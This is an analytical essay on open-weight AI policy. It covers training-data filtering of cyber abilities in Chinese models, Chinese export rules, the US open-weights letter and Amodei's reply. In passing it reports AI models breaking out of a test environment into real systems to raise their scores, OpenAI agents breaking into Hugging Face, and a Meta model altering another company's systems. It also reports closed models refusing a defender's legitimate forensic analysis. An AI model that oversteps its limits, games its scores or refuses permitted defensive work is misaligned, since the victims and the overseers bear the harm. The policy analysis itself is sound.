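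Alibaba announced Qwen4-Max on 16 November. The company kept data on detecting, verifying and repairing flaws and removed data meant to strengthen attacks, according to ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max, marcado por salvaguardas* (2026). Alibaba's internal experts concluded that the model had become much better at defence and safer against offensive use. La Opinión's *Alibaba presenta Qwen4-Max, un modelo de IA con nuevas barreras de seguridad* notes that nobody has independently verified these safety results. Alibaba plans to publish smaller Qwen4 models, according to Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max*, so the public may eventually get filtered weights from Alibaba too, but not for its best model.

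Moonshot, a third company, provides the clearest measurement. It removed cyber-related data from the text and reinforcement-learning exercises used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general coding skills. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. The filtered version failed twice as often (19% versus 9.5%), but it still outperformed its predecessor, so Moonshot had slowed the growth of its open models' hacking ability without reversing it.

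| | Tencent Hy4 | Alibaba Qwen4-Max | Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Published on 20 November | Withheld; smaller Qwen4 models planned | Published; Moonshot had set 4 November as its deadline |
| Material left out | Exploits, reverse engineering, penetration testing | Data meant to strengthen attacks | Cyber-related text and exercises |
| Evidence of a reduction | Audit by Tencent's own laboratories | Review by Alibaba's own experts | 81.0% against 90.5% on Moonshot's own test |

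As far as is known, none of the three has published general scores for the same model with and without the filter, so outsiders can't tell how much the filter reduced general performance. Indirect evidence suggests that the reduction was small. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model in early December by Raschka's measure. In a blind comparison that Tencent ran with its financial technology arm, 213 finance professionals judged answers to 579 real tasks and gave Hy4 the highest average score, 3.04, just ahead of a DeepSeek model at 2.97. These results don't rule out a loss, because other improvements in training may have hidden it.

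*Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) links the reductions to a draft Chinese rule from October that would ban exporting AI attack tools. Moonshot announced its filtered model about a week after the draft appeared, so the draft probably came too late to influence Moonshot's choice of training data.

### Three ways to reduce an ability

The companies kept hazardous material out of the training data, which is the most straightforward method. A developer decides which topics are dangerous, finds and deletes the documents about them, and trains the model on the rest. The model then never learns the material, whereas training a model to refuse leaves that knowledge in place.

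O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this for biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text related to biological threats filtered out. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and did about as well as the others on unrelated tests. They also resisted later training on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times as well as models given protections after training. However, a filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in a prompt or through a search tool.

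Casper and colleagues, whose review shares several authors with the study, say filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training but also threw out many harmless documents. They are unsure whether larger models, which may learn more from each document, need more thorough filtering. Hy4 has more than a hundred times as many parameters as the models in the study. The review also notes that one attempt at filtering, for gpt-oss, was ineffective, so success may depend on details that developers rarely publish.

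Modular training aims to produce a full model and a reduced one from the same training run. The developer labels the hazardous documents and sets up training so the model stores what it learns from them mainly in one separate group of weights. The developer deletes that group before publishing the model, but can keep a complete copy for itself or for vetted users. The method only works if the hazardous knowledge stays in that group, and the model may learn some of it from unlabelled documents and store it in other weights.

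In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited joint research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. He gave no results from the research. He also argued that testing before release should settle whether the risks of open models can be reduced.

A developer can also try to protect a model it has already trained. Unlearning is further training meant to erase particular knowledge, and tamper-resistant training is meant to make the model respond poorly to later attempts to teach it dangerous skills. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel say that researchers have criticised these methods for weakening useful abilities or being too easy to get around, but that it is far too early to dismiss them.

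None of these protections is permanent, because enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, according to Casper and colleagues. Developers can only hope to make this expensive, which may deter a lone criminal, but a government or another AI company could afford it. Z.ai reportedly raised GLM-5.3's hacking ability sharply by fine-tuning alone, which suggests how much a skilled developer can add. A year earlier, OpenAI's extra cyber training had done little for gpt-oss. A plausible explanation for the difference is that GLM-5.2 was a much better general model to start from. If so, filters will protect less as open models improve.

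### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Much of the knowledge that makes a model dangerous in biology is specialised, and a model can write software or analyse a company's accounts without it. A developer can therefore filter out much of the field and still have a product that most customers want. The filtering mainly hurts biologists, including some who work on vaccines.

Hacking is much closer to ordinary programming. Suppose a program reserves space for a 64-character name but never checks the length of what a user types. To fix the program, a model has to notice that a longer name would overwrite other parts of memory, which is also what an attacker needs to notice. OpenAI says that defensive and offensive cyber work often rely on the same underlying knowledge.

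Tencent's choice of data has this problem. Proofs of concept, which are programs that demonstrate a flaw, are worth keeping because they help a maintainer confirm that the flaw is real, but they may also be a first step towards an attack. The filter probably hinders the later stages more, such as turning a crash into control of a machine, which require more specialised techniques.

Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit a dangerous ability so closely tied to a beneficial one. Their review of existing studies gives some reason for doubt, because filtering out an entire field of science or engineering seems to give lasting protection, but filtering out a niche topic within a field does not. A coding model has to learn programming, so a cyber filter can only remove niche topics within that field. Moonshot's results fit this pattern, since the filtered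 Kimi still solved four-fifths of the test.

Xiaojian Li, the founder of Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but not perfect. That seems right for a release like Hy4, where most users lose little because of the filter. But that balance would be a poor reason to publish a model that would be catastrophic if the filter failed.

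### What a reduced model can still limit

A filter also affects the developer's own copy. Unless Tencent trained another version, it has no private Hy4 with the missing abilities, and the release creates no exclusive power. Moonshot's comparison required a version without the measures, so Moonshot has had a better hacking model than the one it published. Modular training would make it easy for every developer to keep such a version. The public would be equally safe in either case, but only a developer that kept the full model would gain an advantage over the public.

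In the areas they cover, better safeguards make open weights a weaker check on closed developers. If the protection is weak, a well-funded ministry could restore the missing abilities and use them to defend itself against a closed developer, but a hostile army could restore them too. Strong protection makes the release safer but leaves the advantage with whoever holds a full model.

**Economic competition** suffers least, because few customers need a model that can write exploits. A bank can still use Hy4 for fund research, and a small firm can repair its spreadsheets with Hy4 flash, a smaller version for which Tencent (2026) charges about $0.07 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. Other companies can also host both models, so the owner of a closed model must take those prices into account. Even Amodei, whose company competes with these models, accepts that open weights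 strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". Security testing is an exception, because Tencent removed the material on penetration testing, which makes Hy4 less of a competitor to closed developers that sell this service.

Cyber defence is harder to judge. If Tencent and Alibaba are right that their models can still find and repair flaws, defenders keep the most useful abilities. But a small drop in the share of flaws that defenders repair can matter a great deal, because an attacker needs only one. Suppose a system has *N* exploitable flaws, the defender repairs each with probability *d*, and an attacker with a full model finds each remaining flaw with probability *a*. If these chances are independent, the attacker finds at least one flaw with probability 1 − (1 − *a*(1 − *d*))^*N*. The table uses 50 flaws and sets *a* at 50%.

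| Share of flaws the defender repairs | Chance that the attacker finds at least one |
|---|---|
| 80% | 99.5% |
| 90% | 92% |
| 99% | 22% |
| 99.9% | 2.5% |

A filter that cuts the defender's coverage from 99% to 90% turns a probable success into a probable failure, while a cut from 90% to 80% hardly changes the outcome because the defender was likely to lose anyway. Real flaws are not independent, and the ones a defender's model misses are often hard for other models to find too, so the attacker's true chances may be lower. An attacker with a much stronger model has less trouble finding those flaws.

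Defenders also lose a way to decide which flaws to repair first. Anthropic's partners found that checking and repairing flaws took more of their time than discovering them, and a working exploit is strong evidence that a flaw is urgent. Hy4's proofs of concept can provide some of this evidence, and defenders can still get the rest from GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published without removing its offensive skills. But GLM-5.3 will fall further behind the best closed models, and if every open developer adopts filters like Tencent's, nobody will publish an up-to-date replacement.

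In biology, the public loses less protection when developers filter dangerous knowledge out of open models. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while defending against it would take years of practical work even in the best case. On that view, having the same model would hardly protect a citizen from an attacker. Filtering out that knowledge removes a serious danger and barely weakens open models as a check on power, except perhaps where the same knowledge would speed up vaccines and treatments.

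The cyber filter seems to have left Hy4's research ability largely intact. Tencent says Hy4 helped improve the company's systems for training smaller models with the same design. Tencent also gave Hy4 140 unsolved mathematics problems and reports that it solved 52, according to IT之家's *腾讯开放 Hy4 数学原始思维链*. One of them, posed in 1961, is to find how many X-ray images are needed to determine a convex shape. Hy4 solved an important case in one of eight attempts and reported failure in the other seven. These are Tencent's own results, but it published the model's reasoning, so mathematicians can check it.

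Outsiders can therefore use a filtered model for research, but neither a filtered nor an unfiltered model would stop a leader with better models and far more chips from moving faster. Filtering would be harder for a model that crossed a threshold for automated AI research, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks define it. The developer would have to weaken the model's programming, mathematics and experimental design, which are among the main things customers want from it. The developer would probably have to choose between publishing the model with those abilities intact and withholding it.

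## Beijing's choice to allow open releases

DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba decided for themselves whether to release their weights, but Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing can stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by law or by other means. He infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Most of the best open-weight models come from China, so a change of mind in Beijing could do more than any one company's policy to make the fourth premise true.

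Webster studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, and much of his account is based on a year of conversations with Chinese and foreign experts. The government's statements and the releases it has allowed are public, but Webster and other analysts mostly infer its reasons for allowing them.

### What Xi endorsed

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), he called the present a rare, historic opportunity to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He then asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control".

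Webster thinks the leadership wants both development and security and has not decided how to trade one against the other. He thinks some observers misread the first passage as a decision in favour of open weights whatever the risk. The phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 national AI plan, written before large language models existed, and a Chinese regulation on generative AI already requires the state to give development and security equal emphasis.

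The second passage is ambiguous too. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of specialists' comments, Rebecca Arcesati points out that "control" in Chinese AI policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. But she notes that Xi referred explicitly to "loss of control", his first known mention of that risk for AI specifically. Xi did not say in the speech how dangerous AI would have to become before control took priority over openness.

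### What China gains from open weights

Beijing's most visible gain is influence abroad. Alibaba's Qwen and other open models have put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, and Webster suggests that people who build on it may think better of China or buy Chinese cloud services. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, sees a chance for Beijing to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology while cheap American open models are scarce. This reading fits Xi's actions in Shanghai, where he promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes and celebrated a new international AI organisation based in the city.

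Open models also put pressure on American companies to lower their prices. Webster suggests this may appeal to Chinese leaders who resent US controls on chip exports. In public, Chinese officials talk much more about shared prosperity and help for poorer countries than about reducing American companies' profits.

The chip controls give companies a more practical reason to publish. A developer that hosts its model needs chips to answer customers, and it can't use those chips to train the next model. Suppose it has 10,000 chips and its customers keep 6,000 of them busy. If it publishes the weights and half of that demand moves to other hosts, it has 7,000 chips for training instead of 4,000. It loses revenue, but that may be worthwhile for a company that cannot buy enough chips at any price.

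*Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, extends the point to manufacturing. Open models reduce the computing power a factory needs to use AI well. As more factories use AI, Chinese industry accumulates data that foreign competitors lack, and American limits on training chips do little to prevent this.

### Alibaba's changes of mind

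Beijing allows companies to release their models openly but doesn't require it. Earlier in 2026, Alibaba offered the most powerful Qwen 3.6 model only through its own service. Webster thinks the most likely reason was commercial, because Alibaba is a huge cloud provider. It has more capacity than a start-up to serve users, and customers who come for Qwen may also buy storage and databases.

With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba resumed publishing the weights of its "Max" models, but it followed Moonshot in asking outside hosting companies for a share of their revenue. This compromise between giving a model away and keeping it slightly weakens the model's effect on prices. For example, a host that spends $1 answering a batch of requests and owes the developer 20% of its revenue (an invented figure) must charge $1.25 to break even.

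Alibaba then withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max in November. By then Beijing had introduced a registration rule for exports of advanced AI, so regulation may have played a part. But Alibaba had closed one flagship model and opened the next before the rule existed, and commercial motives could explain all three decisions. Counting every closed Chinese model as evidence of a government crackdown would therefore overstate the crackdown.

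### Four dangers that could change the policy

Webster thinks the Communist Party is unlikely to close open models over fears that dissidents might use them, though foreign commentators often expect this. People in China have to verify their identity repeatedly to get online and post on large platforms, so the authorities could probably trace anyone who used AI to mobilise a crowd. He adds that Chinese models have some political discipline trained into their weights and that the best ones need hardware worth millions of dollars. These two points are weaker, since a user can retrain a downloaded model and smaller models run on a laptop. His conclusion holds without them, because a dissident with an excellent model still has to reach other people through networks that the state watches.

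Cyberattacks are more likely to lead Beijing to restrict open releases. Criminals or hostile states could turn a Chinese model on Chinese systems, and if a Chinese model caused a catastrophe abroad, China might face recriminations like those over Covid. But Webster doubts that any particular test score would be decisive. China already considers itself very vulnerable to American espionage and sabotage, so a better public hacking tool would change the form of that danger more than add to it. An attacker also needs skill, computing power and a motive. The attackers who matter are those who have all three and are held back only by the quality of today's open models, and nobody knows how many there are.

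Webster asked in mid-August whether officials would tolerate an open model as capable as Claude Mythos. Soon afterwards, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which came close to that level. The release is better evidence than any speech that Beijing's limit, if it had one, was above GLM-5.3's level in the summer. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned of serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which draws on Reuters. But the models he named were Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, both American and closed.

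Webster imagines a demonstration, preferably in a laboratory, that a model can help create a new pathogen. He suggests this could frighten leaders into acting, but they might require developers to filter training data or strengthen refusals and still allow downloads. He may be right about their response, but stronger refusals would give little protection once anyone could download the model.

The last danger Webster discusses is a model that escapes control or behaves in ways nobody intended. Chinese officials may be counting on the fact that their models trail American ones. Webster estimates that the best Chinese open models are roughly six months behind the best American ones, so Americans would probably encounter a new danger first, and Beijing could then block the next release or demand a specific fix.

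This works only if the danger of an American model becomes public before a Chinese developer publishes comparable weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out, so a problem that took three months to emerge would have come too late. Accidents during internal testing give earlier warning, as the July attack on Hugging Face did, but only when the American company detects and discloses them.

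Of the four possible causes of a real restriction, a cyberattack that people trace to a Chinese open model seems to me the most likely, followed by an American loss-of-control accident. The policy could last for years or change within a week, depending on whether and when either happens.

### What Framework 3.0 says about open weights

On 14 September China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, published the third annual version of its AI safety framework. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), research institutes and companies helped draft it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator.

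TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) covers open and closed models in one paragraph on unreliable safety mechanisms. According to the framework, users of an open model may remove, weaken or bypass its safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy at once. The vendor of a closed model designs its safeguards centrally and on its own, the rules are opaque, outsiders struggle to audit the safeguards, and users cannot adjust them. An official Chinese document thus accepts both the main safety objection to open weights and part of the case for them.

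The framework calls innovation the "first priority" while giving development and security equal weight. It warns that AI is spreading the ability to attack computer networks, and that self-improving technology may move beyond human prediction and control. One passage describes models that broke out of a test environment and into real external systems to raise their scores, which closely resembles what happened at Hugging Face. This lends some support to Webster's last point, since Chinese officials do seem to study American accidents.

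The law scholar Wen Yuheng said the framework was not mandatory but would serve regulators as a yardstick for judging companies, in a state television interview reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The presenter added that it lists prohibited conduct in downloading and using open models. That could matter because a Chinese company that ignores it takes a risk even when no law is involved. But *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) had already found growing concern about the abuse of open models in the framework's previous version, and a year of stronger open releases followed that version.

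### A licence to publish

The commerce ministry has gone further towards binding rules. In July, *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the ministry had discussed limits on foreign access with leading companies. The talks covered open and closed models, including unreleased ones. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) inferred that Beijing wanted the kind of control Washington already had over models like Mythos.

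On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of exports that the country bans or licenses. A company would need a licence to export a model's weights or source code if the model has at least two trillion parameters, took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, or ranks in the world's top ten on certain measures, according to a summary by the law firm Akin, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Kimi K3 meets the parameter threshold. No Chinese model had reached the computation threshold in October, and the closest had used about a fifth of that amount, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

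The proposal treats ways of reaching such a model very differently.

| How a foreign user gets the model | Treatment in the draft | Who could cut the user off later |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads weights that are already public | Exempt | Nobody |
| Downloads weights published under the new rules | Automatic licence | Nobody, once they are out |
| Uses the developer's app or API | Outside the controls | The developer |
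| Uses a copy on the developer's own servers abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence | The developer |
| Runs a privately supplied copy on foreign servers | Ordinary licence | Nobody can switch it off, but officials could refuse the next version |

In *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, Colville reads the draft's automatic licences as a sign that the ministry wants to monitor open releases more than prevent them. Such licences usually take ten working days for imported goods, and a similar wait would lengthen Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag from 64 days to 78. But Colville warns that the ministries could later use the same procedure to delay or block a release. According to ChinaTalk, companies have an incentive to publish their largest models before the rule becomes final, so a threat of restriction may briefly increase open-weight releases.

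One entry in the draft looks much more like a release threshold. It would ban exports of AI that generates malicious code, evades defences and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, if the AI exceeds specified performance levels. The automatic licence covers only restricted technologies, not banned ones. It is unclear whether the ban would cover a general-purpose model with strong hacking skills. If it did, the Chinese state would be limiting the publication of weights in the area where open models are advancing fastest.

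The catalogue was still a draft in late November, but companies have had to register covered exports since the day of the announcement. etnet's *DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026) relays a claim from a state broadcaster's social media account that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and completed open releases and overseas licensing within a week. The broadcaster has an interest in making the rule look harmless, but the releases would be easy to check.

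### Who would keep what Beijing closed

The draft governs transfers out of China, not use inside the country. If the ministry refused a licence for a dangerous model, its developer could still use the model and supply it to a Chinese ministry or the army. Another of the proposed bans covers high-performance agents for defence and core government systems, which suggests that officials value such agents and want to keep them in China. There is little public evidence on how far Chinese agencies already use unreleased models, but it is fairly safe to infer that they would use one they had closed to others.

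If Beijing stopped allowing open releases, foreign customers might still be able to rent the model, but the Chinese government could order its developer to cut them off. Ordinary people in China would also lose the download, because weights on a public website are available both in China and abroad. Outsiders would no longer have open models as a counterweight, while the state would lose only the influence that open releases bring.

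The influence Beijing gains from open releases discourages it from restricting them. Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* notes that restrictions could undermine Beijing's claim to offer poorer countries a cheaper and more open alternative to American AI. Baker McKenzie's *A shifting AI policy landscape* predicts "selective openness", in which Beijing leaves good-enough models open and restricts the most advanced. That would preserve most of Beijing's influence. It would make little difference to a hospital in Nairobi, but a government that feared a Chinese cyberattack would have to defend itself with weaker models than the attacker's.

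This applies the argument's conclusion to a state instead of a developer, and in one respect the result is worse. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, Z.ai could still publish a rival, but no Chinese developer could safely publish a model that Beijing had forbidden. Developers elsewhere could still publish one, though the best American open models were further behind. If Washington restricted its own companies in the same way, the two governments could still limit each other's power with models that neither shares. Their citizens, and every country without a frontier developer, would have to rely on older open weights.

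## The American open-weights letter and its critics

The US government was considering whether to stop Americans from using the open-weight models that the Chinese government was letting its companies publish. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations responded with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open models keep the gains of AI from concentrating in a few hands. But they did not say whether companies should publish models above a release threshold, and developers could sign without intending to publish their own best models.

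### What prompted the letter

On 20 July, four days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, reports appeared that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* reports that nearly 200 start-ups wrote to President Trump the same day, warning that a ban on Chinese open models would raise their costs and entrench a few American suppliers.

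Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, then shared the industry letter in his first post on X. The first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic did not sign, but by 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had done so, including Amazon, according to Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

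OpenAI's signature was somewhat surprising. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. On 23 July, when journalists asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, about a ban, he said that "having more models is a good thing" but did not directly oppose one, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). The letter doesn't commit signatories to anything, so OpenAI could sign it without changing its position much.

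### What the signatories claim and request

The signatories' argument about concentration is mostly economic. If many organisations can build on advanced models, developers, clouds and application companies face more competition, and customers are less likely to be locked into one supplier. The signatories also argue on safety grounds that a few closed models are single points of failure and can go wrong in ways outsiders cannot detect. That week, OpenAI had disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face.

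Open models well below the frontier can provide most of these benefits. The signatories advise organisations to reserve "frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems" and use cheaper, specialised models for everything else. They seem to expect customers to keep paying for the strongest models when they need them.

The signatories make a more ambitious claim about defence, that defenders need models with "comparable capabilities" because attackers use advanced AI. If attackers have a frontier model, someone would have to publish the weights of a similarly capable model or give defenders access to one in another way, but the letter does not commit the signatories to either.

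The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They want thorough testing, and protections that respond to demonstrated harms. They ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also want the government to pursue unlawful copying of closed models without restricting distillation in general.

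The letter neither names nor rules out a capability level at which weights should stay closed. The word "premature" leaves room for restrictions later, but the signatories give no test for when they would be justified. Waiting for demonstrated harm is a poor test because nobody can reverse a release. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, argues that no law can both let anyone publish any open model and deal with catastrophic risks.

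Meta, OpenAI and Google all have safety frameworks with their own thresholds for what they release. They can sign the letter without contradicting these frameworks, because the letter is about what the government should prohibit, and a company can defend everyone's freedom to publish dangerous weights without ever publishing any itself.

In August the US government left open-weight models out of its voluntary security reviews, which give officials up to 30 days with a model before release. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* defends the exemption, arguing that users will soon modify the weights and make any test of the original out of date. But that is a reason to test what retraining can do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, while the developer can still withhold the model. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's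 AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* points to Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, which altered another company's internal systems during a misconfigured test. It argues that the next version should not be tested less strictly just because Meta plans to publish its weights.

### Who gains when someone else publishes

Most signatories profit from open models in general, whether or not anyone publishes a frontier model.

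| Type of signatory | How open models help it | What publishing its own best model would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers, such as Nvidia and AMD | Customers who run their own models need chips | Little, because it mainly sells hardware |
| Cloud companies, such as Microsoft and CoreWeave | It can rent out servers to run other developers' models | Little, unless it also sells access to a leading model |
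| Application companies, such as Box and Replit | Models cost less, and no single supplier can cut it off | Usually nothing, because it has no frontier model |
| Open-weight developers, such as Mistral and Reflection | It can continue its business | Little, because it already publishes models |
| Closed developers, such as OpenAI and Google | It can use smaller open models to attract developers | Much of what it earns from selling access |

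Potential savings help explain why Palantir signed the letter. Suppose an application company spends $10 million a year on closed models and could do 70% of the work with open ones at a fifth of the price. Switching that work would cut its bill to $4.4 million, whoever published the weights. AI Central's *Cui Bono* reports that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, had complained three weeks earlier that AI pricing had "gone completely wrong". Palantir was also working with Nvidia on custom open-weight models for government agencies.

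A closed developer has different incentives. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it makes $10 billion a year from its best model. Weaker open models might take $1 billion of that by attracting routine work. But if the developer published its best model, every cloud company could sell the same service, and the developer might lose $8 billion. It might therefore tolerate open models, or even publish small ones, while keeping its best model closed.

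OpenAI and Google may also have wanted to discourage government controls that could later affect them. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* notes that US export controls had taken Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks that summer. In *Open letters about AI development*, the developer and blogger Simon Willison remarks in passing that this made the signatories' worry about restrictions reasonable.

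The signatories' commercial motives do not make their claims false. If more hospitals run their own models, Nvidia sells more chips and the hospitals also depend less on OpenAI. But checking power at the frontier would require a company with a large lead to share it, and these motives give it no reason to do so.

### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July that his company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

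His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than America's and use them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He argues that open weights make no difference to this danger, because the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights may increase this risk, but that banning American businesses from using them would not stop criminals.

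Anthropic therefore supports three measures:

1. Stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
2. Deter industrial-scale distillation.
3. Require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. These would eventually have to be global, and Amodei thinks China might cooperate to prevent biological attacks.

The third measure comes closer to a release threshold than anything in the letter, but Amodei does not say what should happen when a model fails the test. If the government blocked the model's release, every developer within the government's reach would have to withhold dangerous weights, which would largely make the argument's fourth premise true. If the test only produced a report, a developer could publish the weights anyway. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, also found Anthropic's position ambiguous,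 because the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

Even without a ban, the first two measures could weaken open weights as a check on American companies, because Chinese developers of open models would probably fall further behind with fewer chips and less distillation. Amodei would presumably accept a weaker check to keep China behind. But neither of his two fears is about what a leading American company might do with its own advantage, a danger that Anthropic at least partly addresses in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

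Amodei also rejects the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology.

Anthropic has commercial interests too. It sells closed models, investors valued it at $965 billion in May, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. AI Central observes that chip controls and action against distillation would protect the money Anthropic spends on training. Still, Amodei opposes a ban on Chinese open models, the measure that would most directly shield his company from competition. The tests he proposes would also apply to Anthropic.

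### What the Hugging Face case supports

Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 in July is the signatories' best example of open models helping a defender. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that an attacker used a malicious dataset to run code on one of its servers, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. An AI monitoring system flagged the intrusion.

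Staff then wanted AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, they first tried closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and completed the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

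The case gives little support to the claim that defenders need capabilities comparable to their attackers'. The attackers were GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model. GLM-5.2, which CAISI had found about as capable in general as the much older GPT-5.2, was still good enough to reconstruct the attack. But it did not prevent the break-in, and a defender trying to find flaws before a stronger attacker does might need a much better model.

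Hugging Face might also have solved the refusal problem with a closed model if it had belonged to a trusted access programme like OpenAI's before the attack. That programme gives approved defenders fewer restrictions, and OpenAI later admitted the company to it, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines.

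Running the model privately still let Hugging Face keep all the records, which included stolen credentials, on its own systems, which trusted access could not have offered. Hugging Face also did not yet know whose model had attacked it. If it had used a model from OpenAI, it would have sent the evidence to the company responsible for the breach. OpenAI disclosed its role within days, and there is no sign that it would have interfered, but an investigator should not have to depend on the company under investigation. In this case, an open model some way behind the frontier helped an outsider check a powerful developer.

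Having the same model as the attacker is also a modest goal. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thezvi calls this "the bad scenario", though not as bad as the attacker having a better model. He would prefer to give defenders an advantage, as Anthropic tried to do with Mythos Preview. Publishing a model's weights rules out that advantage for that model.

### The cost of helping amateurs make weapons

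In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considered models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimated that publishing their weights would lead to roughly 100,000 more expected deaths a year than if only well-protected closed models had this ability.

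This is an average over many possible futures, in most of which few people would die. Greenblatt assumes that the releases would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like Covid, which he says killed about 30 million people, by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1% gives an expected toll of 30,000. The increase would have to be about 0.33% for pandemics of that size alone to bring the expected toll to 100,000. Deadlier pandemics, or attacks that inspire imitators, could also raise the toll to 100,000.

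He stresses that the estimate is very uncertain because it depends on how many reasonably competent people want to attempt such an attack. A year without an attack would be only weak evidence against his estimate, since a 0.33% yearly risk would usually produce no attack for centuries.

Greenblatt values the loss of life and wider economic damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large. But he thinks that open models at this level probably do more good than harm, because they reduce the risk of AI systems taking over, which he puts at about 30%. Outside researchers can study and retrain them, and the public learns sooner what AI can do. That awareness might also help prevent people from using AI to stage a coup. He therefore advises people worried about these larger risks not to campaign against such releases, though he does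 not campaign for them either.

His conclusion depends on a very small probability. With eight billion people alive, 100,000 deaths equal, in expectation, a one-in-80,000 chance of everyone dying. If a year of open releases reduced the chance of extinction by more than that, they would prevent more deaths in expectation than they caused. Nobody can measure an effect that small, and open releases could instead raise the risk, since they might also speed up dangerous AI development. One commenter objected that safety researchers barely used the largest open models and mostly worked with small ones. If so, developers could provide much of the research benefit by publishing only small models, which would become dangerous later than large ones.

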